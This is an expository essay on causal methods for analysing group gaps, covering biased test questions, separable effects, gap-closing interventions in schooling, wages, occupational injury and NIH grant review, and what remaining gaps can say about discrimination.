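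Even with ability measured perfectly and no unmeasured confounders, the data may not single out vocabulary. Take people at one level of mathematical ability, and suppose that 40 percent of them have a strong English background and 60 percent a weak one. They answer a question like this:

| | Strong English background | Weak English background |
|---|---|---|
| Share with low income | 30% | 80% |
| Correct answers, low income | 60% | 50% |
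| Correct answers, high income | 80% | 70% |
| Correct answers, everyone | 74% | 54% |

The raw difference is 20 points. The difference is 10 points at either level of income, so half of the raw difference comes from income. Overall, 60 percent of these people have low incomes. If both groups had that mix of incomes, 68 percent of the people with a strong background and 58 percent of those with a weak one would answer correctly. Adjusting for income improves on a standard DIF test, which would have given a difference of 20 points.

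The calculation used only people's group, income and answers, so it does not show that vocabulary is worth 10 points. If everyone with a weak background also reads English slowly, and nobody with a strong background does, the same calculation gives 10 points for reading speed. It would give 10 points for any other component that tracked the group perfectly.

Here are three possibilities, with the share of correct answers that each predicts for every combination of the two components.

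| | Small vocabulary, slow reading | Large vocabulary, slow reading | Small vocabulary, fast reading | Large vocabulary, fast reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only vocabulary matters | 58% | 68% | 58% | 68% |
| Only reading speed matters | 58% | 58% | 68% | 68% |
| Each contributes half | 58% | 63% | 63% | 68% |

The three possibilities agree in the first and last columns, which are the only ones we can observe if both components track the group perfectly. A larger sample would make those two numbers more precise but would not help us choose between the rows. *Generalized interpretation and identification of separable effects in competing event settings* (2020) says that without a trial of all four combinations, researchers have to rely on assumptions they cannot test. *Encoding and inference on separable effects for sustained treatments* (2025) makes the same point about sustained treatments.

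Suk and Lyu rule out the second and third rows by assuming that, once we know a person's vocabulary, ability and background, also knowing their group doesn't help us predict how they will answer. They say in an appendix that without this assumption the formula gives only a statistical comparison. The claim that vocabulary is the cause therefore comes from what we already believe about the question. That may be reasonable for "tricycle", where reading the question shows what could go wrong, but it is less convincing for "quarter", which most American adults probably know.

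In the study of 2,200 adults, Suk and Lyu assigned people to the strong or weak English background group by whether they scored at least half marks on a vocabulary test. A native speaker with a low score would therefore count as having a weak English background. This makes the study an ordinary comparison of people with high and low vocabulary scores. Reading speed, which the study did not adjust for, could bias that comparison without tracking the group perfectly, if people with high scores tend to read faster and faster reading helps with word problems.

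### Can a component track a group perfectly?

For the basketball question, Suk and Lyu say that perfect tracking probably held in the 1980s, when being a boy meant a lot of exposure to sports and being a girl meant little. They also defend it more generally by drawing on the "bundle of sticks" view of race. If a society's roles and expectations are part of what gender is, it's natural to think that everyone of a given gender has the exposure that goes with it.

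But a lesson on the rules of basketball changes what one student knows, not what society typically offers girls, and a student's knowledge never tracked gender perfectly. Suk and Lyu need a single component that tracks the group and that a lesson can change, and such a component is hard to find.

The estimate will also be off if group membership tracks the cause imperfectly. Suppose that knowing the word "tricycle" raises a student's chance of a correct answer by 20 points, and that 80 percent of English learners and 10 percent of other students don't know it. The two groups' average chances of a correct answer will then differ by only 14 points, even if the groups are otherwise the same.

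If tracking is imperfect, however, we can separate the components. For example, if some English learners have large vocabularies and some native speakers have small ones, we can begin to fill in the missing columns of the table. Suk and Lyu suggest that researchers who doubt that tracking is perfect should look for data on all four combinations of the components and analyze them as a treatment with four versions.

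This would be a better study than one that relies on perfect tracking, but it needs a measure of each component, not just a record of each student's group. It would also still be observational. An English learner with a large vocabulary may have acquired it by reading a lot, which could help her with word problems in other ways.

### A trial of the tricycle question

A randomized trial would avoid most of these problems. Suppose that researchers recruit English learners who are about to take an algebra test, and draw lots to decide who gets which of two short lessons. One teaches that a bicycle has two wheels and a tricycle three, and the other teaches unrelated words. A second draw decides who gets extra time, which should make up for slow reading. This gives four groups:

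- the unrelated lesson and normal time
- the vocabulary lesson and normal time
- the unrelated lesson and extra time
- the vocabulary lesson and extra time

If only vocabulary matters, the lesson will help and the extra time won't. If only reading speed matters, the reverse will happen. The researchers would need about 360 students in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 58 to 68 percent between two of the groups.

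Because the groups would be drawn by lot, the researchers could compare average results without choosing anchors or estimating anyone's ability. To find out whether the lesson helped strong students more than weak ones, they could first give everyone an algebra test with very few words.

The study should also include students who are not English learners. These students presumably already know what a tricycle is, so the lesson shouldn't help them much. If it helped them as much as the English learners, the question would be badly worded for everyone, and the word would not explain why English learners do worse than equally able classmates. As a further check, the test should include some questions without difficult words. If the lesson raised scores on those too, it must have done something besides teach vocabulary, such as calm the students' nerves.

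An examination board could learn more about the tricycle question from such a trial than from a very large set of ordinary answer sheets. It would be less useful for the basketball question, because a lesson given today can't show what girls in the 1980s knew about basketball.

A board could randomize the question instead of the students' lessons, printing "tricycles" on half of the test papers and "tricycles (3 wheels)" on the other half. This would be cheaper, and it would directly test the change the board is considering. Suk and Lyu argue that test developers may be reluctant to pay for revisions without evidence of a cause. That is a good reason to run a trial when a revision would be expensive, or when removing a question would leave part of the subject untested. But adding "(3 wheels)" costs almost nothing and doesn't give away any of the algebra, so a board could reasonably do it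 as soon as someone noticed the problem.

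## Asking how much of a group gap an intervention would close

Printing "tricycles (3 wheels)" on half of the test papers would show how much of the gap between English learners and other students the hint closes, without changing who is an English learner. Researchers ask similar questions about schools, hospitals and employers. They leave everyone's group as it is, change something else, and ask what happens to the gap.

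### When a treatment helps one group more

Holland proposed a version of this in his 2003 paper, where race enters causal studies through its *interaction* with variables that can be treatments, meaning a treatment's effect may differ between groups. Suppose coaching before a test raises native speakers' scores by 3 points on average and English learners' scores by 8. Language status then modifies the effect of coaching. We can say this without imagining any student with a different first language, because only the coaching has to change. Holland's own example used tests designed to alter the distribution of Black and White test takers' scores, so the treatment was the choice of test.

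A difference in effects is also a change in the gap, as *Measuring Changes in Disparity Gaps* (2022) points out. Write μ_d(w) for the average score of group w under condition d, where d is 1 with coaching and 0 without, and w is 1 for native speakers and 0 for English learners. The gap under condition d is γ_d = μ_d(1) − μ_d(0), and the effect of coaching in group w is τ_w = μ_1(w) − μ_0(w). It follows that

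γ_1 − γ_0 = τ_1 − τ_0

If coaching raises native speakers' scores by 3 points on average and non-native speakers' scores by 8, a 15-point gap when nobody has coaching will shrink to 10 points when everybody has it. Under Holland's rule, neither gap is an effect of language status, but the 5-point reduction is an effect of coaching, and a randomized trial could estimate it.

A treatment can also widen a gap without harming anyone. Qiu (2025), in *Public Financing and Racial Disparities*, found that increases in local government spending improved employment, working hours and income for White adults but not for Black or Hispanic adults. Test scores then rose for White children but not for the other children.

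Existing treatments may not differ enough in their effects to narrow a gap. *Hiding a Gap Does Not Close It* (2026) analyzed 30 experiments, each comparing two teaching conditions. Completion rates were about 64 percent for students with low earlier achievement and 82 percent for those with high achievement. Choosing a condition separately for each group did not detectably narrow this 18-point gap. Even a rule that used hindsight to make the gap as small as possible in each experiment narrowed it by only 3.6 points on average, partly by giving high achievers the condition that was worse for them. Extra help for low achievers might have done more, but the experiments didn't test that.

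### What a race coefficient can mean

Most research on group gaps uses surveys, not experiments. A researcher might fit this equation to data on Black and White adults, where "race" is 1 for Black people and 0 for White people, and "status" is the income and education of the family they grew up in:

average wage = b_0 + b_1 × race + b_2 × status

VanderWeele and Robinson (2014), in *On the causal interpretation of race in regressions*, suggest reading b_1 as the racial inequality that would remain if childhood status had the same distribution in both groups. Although people often call b_1 the effect of race, the treatment on this reading is childhood status, and race only determines whose wages we compare.

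This reading requires that, among people of the same race, age and gender, nothing unmeasured affects both their family's status in childhood and their later wages. A parent's poor health could violate this if it lowered the family's income and disrupted the child's schooling. The equation must also have the right form. If a richer family helped White children more than Black children, the remaining gap would vary with status, and one number could not describe it. But the researcher doesn't have to adjust for everything that influenced a person's race, as she would if race were the treatment.

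The interpretation of b_1 also depends on when the researcher measures status. If she adds people's adult status to the regression, b_1 becomes the gap that would remain after equalizing that too.

Clark and Madelyn Glymour objected that race and sex are causes, and VanderWeele and Robinson (2014) replied in *Rejoinder* that they had never denied it. People who agree with either the Glymours or Holland can therefore use the method.

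### Four ways to make two groups equal

Jackson and VanderWeele (2017), in *Decomposition analysis to identify intervention targets for reducing disparities*, also take no side on whether race is a cause. They reanalyzed survey data on American men who were 14 to 22 in 1979 and in their early forties when the survey recorded their wages. The Black men's hourly wages were 0.41 log points, or about 34 percent, lower than the White men's. The economist Roland Fryer had found that most of this gap disappears among men with equal scores on a test they took when young. But Fryer had not adjusted for childhood status, so family background could explain part of his result.

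Jackson and VanderWeele estimated how the wage gap would change if Black men had the same distribution of childhood status, test scores or both as White men.

| What becomes equal | Gap before | Gap after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Childhood status | −0.41 | −0.30 | 26% |
| Test scores, among men of the same childhood status | −0.30 | −0.11 | 65% |
| Childhood status and test scores | −0.41 | −0.11 | 74% |
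| Test scores only | −0.41 | −0.14 | 66% |

The second row starts from a smaller gap because it compares only men from similar families, as a standard analysis of indirect effects does. This comparison gives a Black boy from a poor family the scores typical of White boys from poor families, which are already low. It also leaves out the difference in childhood poverty between the two groups. In this sample, 49 percent of the Black men and 10 percent of the White men grew up in poverty.

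The last row is the new one. It gives Black boys as a group the same spread of scores as White boys as a group, and leaves their families as they were. To estimate it, Jackson and VanderWeele calculate

remaining gap = B + k × (T − S)

Here T is the total gap, S is the gap among men of equal childhood status, B is the gap among men with equal childhood status and equal test scores, and k is the share of childhood status's effect on wages that does not run through test scores. If childhood status affected wages only through test scores, k would be 0, and equalizing test scores would do as much as equalizing both. To get from B = −0.11 to −0.14, k must be about a quarter.

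The estimate assumes that the effect of test scores is unconfounded among men of the same race and childhood status. Jackson and VanderWeele acknowledge that their data lack some family background information, such as the parents' occupations. The estimate is also imprecise. The remaining gap of −0.14 has a standard error of 0.10, so the true gap could be close to zero or more than twice as large.

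When Jackson and VanderWeele equalized years of education instead of test scores, the wage gap fell by only 27 percent. They conclude that the kind of educational intervention matters critically, which brings back the problem of ambiguous treatments. Nobody can set a boy's test score directly. A school could raise it with better teaching or by drilling him in old test questions, and the drilling might not raise his wages. Holland classified scholastic achievement as an attribute, so by his rule they have replaced one non-manipulable variable with another. The 66 percent is best understood as a reason to look for policies that raise skills, not as an estimate of what any particular policy would achieve.

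### Equal access to algebra

A school can change access to a class more easily than it can change a test score. Lundberg (2024), in *The Gap-Closing Estimand*, recommends studying how much a gap would close if we intervened to equalize a treatment, such as access to college. (An *estimand* is the quantity a study tries to estimate.)

Suppose that native speakers average 75 points on an algebra test and English learners average 60. The school gives full algebra instruction to 80 percent of the native speakers but only 40 percent of the learners, and puts everyone else in a reduced course. The learners average 69 with full instruction and 54 without it, so their overall average is

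0.4 × 69 + 0.6 × 54 = 60

If 80 percent of them had full instruction, it would be

0.8 × 69 + 0.2 × 54 = 66

Equal access would therefore close 6 of the 15 points and leave 9.

This holds only if instruction is unconfounded among the learners. Suppose the school picked learners who were already good at algebra, and their head start explains 10 of the 15 points between 69 and 54. Full instruction would then add only 5 points, and equal access would close only 2 points of the gap. The extra places would also have to be as good as the existing ones, which they might not be if the school had to crowd its classrooms. But we don't have to know why some students are English learners and others are native speakers.

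We also need the native speakers' results to see how other kinds of equality would affect the gap. Say they average 77 with full instruction and 67 without it.

| Who gets full instruction | Native speakers | English learners | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of native speakers, 40% of learners | 75 | 60 | 15 |
| 80% of both | 75 | 66 | 9 |
| 40% of both | 71 | 60 | 11 |
| Everyone | 77 | 69 | 8 |
| No one | 67 | 54 | 13 |

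The school could close 4 points of the gap by taking places away from native speakers, which wouldn't help any learners. Anyone who reports how much of a gap an intervention would close should therefore also report what happens to each group. The last two rows differ by 5 points because full instruction adds 15 points for learners and 10 for native speakers, which is the kind of interaction Holland had in mind.

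We also have to decide what counts as equal access. Suppose the school gives full instruction to every native speaker with strong earlier marks and to half of the other native speakers, but to 40 percent of learners regardless of their marks. If 60 percent of native speakers and 20 percent of learners have strong marks, applying the native speakers' rule to learners would give full instruction to 60 percent of them, compared with 80 percent of native speakers. Assuming that full instruction adds 15 points for strong and weak learners alike, this would close only 3 points of the gap.

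*Meaningful causal decompositions in health equity research* (2019) calls variables *allowable* if we are willing to let them explain a difference, as with earlier marks in this example. *Estimation Strategies for Causal Decomposition Analysis with Allowability Specifications* (2026) uses these variables to define the intervention. The advantaged group keeps its existing treatment, and each member of the disadvantaged group gets a treatment drawn at random from those of advantaged people with the same allowable characteristics.

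Age is often easy to accept as an allowable difference between groups. *Evaluating Effects of Multilevel Interventions on Disparity in Health and Healthcare Decisions* notes that Black participants in trials of treatments for high blood pressure are often younger than White ones, and that younger adults are more likely to get their blood pressure under control. Comparing people of the same age prevents the age difference from hiding the barriers that Black patients face. Earlier marks are a harder case. If a learner's marks are weak because she couldn't follow her teacher's English, treating them as allowable would mean using that injustice to justify a later one.

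In real schools, access to advanced classes can be unequal even among students with similar marks. *Actionable Insights from Observational Data* (2026) studied enrollment in advanced English language arts classes. Students with above-average earlier achievement were likely to benefit from these classes, according to the study's model, but among them, Black and Hispanic students from poorer families were the least likely to enroll.

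### Dangerous jobs and disability

Black workers in the United States are more likely than White workers to hold jobs with high injury rates. In *The Causal Impact of Segregation on a Disparity*, Lundberg (2025) asks how much this contributes to a gap in health. The data cover 244,224 employed people aged 25 to 60 who had no work-limiting disability when first surveyed. A year later, 2.8 percent of the Black workers and 2.2 percent of the White workers reported one.

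In Lundberg's hypothetical intervention, a person's chance of getting each of 451 occupations depends only on education. The probability of occupation d for someone with education e is the share of all people with that education who hold it:

P(occupation = d | education = e)

A statistical model predicts each person's risk of disability in each occupation, using people of the same race with similar age, education and health who worked in it. Lundberg then averages these risks, giving more weight to more common occupations. For someone who didn't finish high school, the average includes the risks of working as a janitor, a cook or a farm worker, but not as a high school teacher.

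The Black-White gap would fall from 0.59 to 0.35 percentage points, or about 41 percent. The article reports a 61 percent reduction, which is inconsistent with these figures and falls outside the article's own confidence interval of 27 to 56 percent. The gap would narrow partly because White workers' risk would rise slightly, as more of them would hold dangerous jobs.

Hispanic workers had a lower rate of new disabilities than White workers even though they held more dangerous jobs. Equalizing occupations would therefore increase their advantage by an estimated 77 percent, though the estimate is too uncertain to rule out no change. So a group can be treated unequally even when the gap is small or in its favor.

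The largest threat to these estimates is that the survey measures health only roughly. Health problems it missed may have led people into particular jobs. The intervention also does not change inequality in education or differences within an occupation, such as Black taxi drivers working in more dangerous areas than White ones.

Lundberg limits the conclusion to what would happen if a few people were assigned to jobs this way. If thousands of White workers became roofers, they might use their political influence to get better safety rules, and roofing would become less dangerous for everyone. Similarly, a place in the algebra class may be worth less to each student when many more students have one.

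### The 9 points that remain

Economists have long used the Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition to split group gaps into "explained" and "unexplained" parts, and they usually attribute the unexplained part to discrimination. In the algebra example, they would attribute the 9-point gap that remains under equal access to discrimination. But some of that gap may come from students missing a year of school when their families moved, or from trouble reading the questions.

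The remaining gap also depends on what we choose to equalize. If extra time on the test would close another 4 points of the remaining 9, 5 would be left, although nobody would have become less prejudiced. The remaining gap can also understate the effect of other disadvantages. If learners' parents pay for more tutoring, and this raises the learners' average by 3 points, then other disadvantages must lower it by 12 to leave a gap of 9.

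### The 6 points that would close

Attributing the 6 points to unequal instruction doesn't show that they are fair, either. A counselor may have kept learners out of the full course because he assumed that anyone with an accent was bad at mathematics.

*Causal decomposition of Black-white disparities in NIH's selection of proposals* (Prakash, Lee and Erosheva, 2026) has the same difficulty. It analyzes applications to the US National Institutes of Health from 2014 to 2016. Reviewers gave each proposal a preliminary score, and panels then discussed about half of the proposals, including 56.4 percent of those from White researchers and 43.9 percent of those from Black researchers. If Black applicants had received preliminary scores like those of White applicants, only 0.1 percentage points of the gap would have remained, with an interval from −2.7 to 2.9. Equalizing career stage, type of degree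 and the institution's funding hardly reduced the gap.

These results suggest that the gap arises before the panels choose what to discuss, but they don't show whether the scores were fair. The reviewers could see the applicants' names. Prakash and colleagues cite one experiment in which removing names and other identifying details halved the difference in scores between Black and White applicants, and another in which swapping the names on identical proposals had little or no effect. The analysis also assumes that no unmeasured aspect of a proposal's quality affected both its score and the decision to discuss it.

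The same question arises with the gender pay gap. *Targeting mediating mechanisms of social disparities with an interventional effects framework* (2024) estimates that the gap in western Germany would have been about 71 percent smaller in 2017 if women had had the same work experience and kinds of jobs as men of the same age and education. If a woman had a different kind of job because her employer repeatedly refused to promote her, her lost pay would count toward the 71 percent.

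### Who is wronged and what can be fixed

This approach may seem to avoid what people who complain of discrimination are asking. The National Research Council's 2004 chapter *Causal Inference and the Assessment of Racial Discrimination* holds that measuring discrimination requires asking what would have happened to a nonwhite person if he or she had been white. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann report that social scientists and some Supreme Court justices likewise define disparate treatment, the legal term for treating someone worse because of race, as an outcome that race caused. Researchers who study how to close gaps often decline to make causal claims about group membership itself. For example, *Graph-based causal variance decompositions* (2026) separates the pathways between group membership and an outcome, but does not interpret the result as the effect of changing anyone's group.

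The objection has some force. The 6 points would be the same whether the counselor was prejudiced, the algebra class clashed with compulsory English lessons, or learners' parents didn't know they had to apply. These explanations differ greatly in who is to blame, if anyone is. Coaching could also narrow a gap that nobody wrongly created.

One reply is that defining the intervention raises the moral question again. *Meaningful causal decompositions in health equity research* argues that a hypothetical intervention should reflect a judgment about which differences are inequitable. We had to make that judgment to choose between closing 6 points of the gap and closing 3, because the choice depended on whether weak marks could justify denying a learner a place.

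Knowing what can be fixed may also help us decide who is being wronged. Suppose a school board learns that equal access would raise learners' scores by 6 points, can afford the places, and refuses to provide them without a good reason. The board is now treating the learners unfairly, even if the original difference in access was an accident. Researchers could test whether counselors are prejudiced by showing them student files that differ only in language status.

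A board can use that experiment and the estimate of 6 points to answer different questions, and it would benefit from asking both. Neither is enough to decide an individual complaint. If the school turned Ana away from the full course, a court would still have to decide whether the school would have admitted her if she had been a native speaker, and how much algebra she would have learned in that course.
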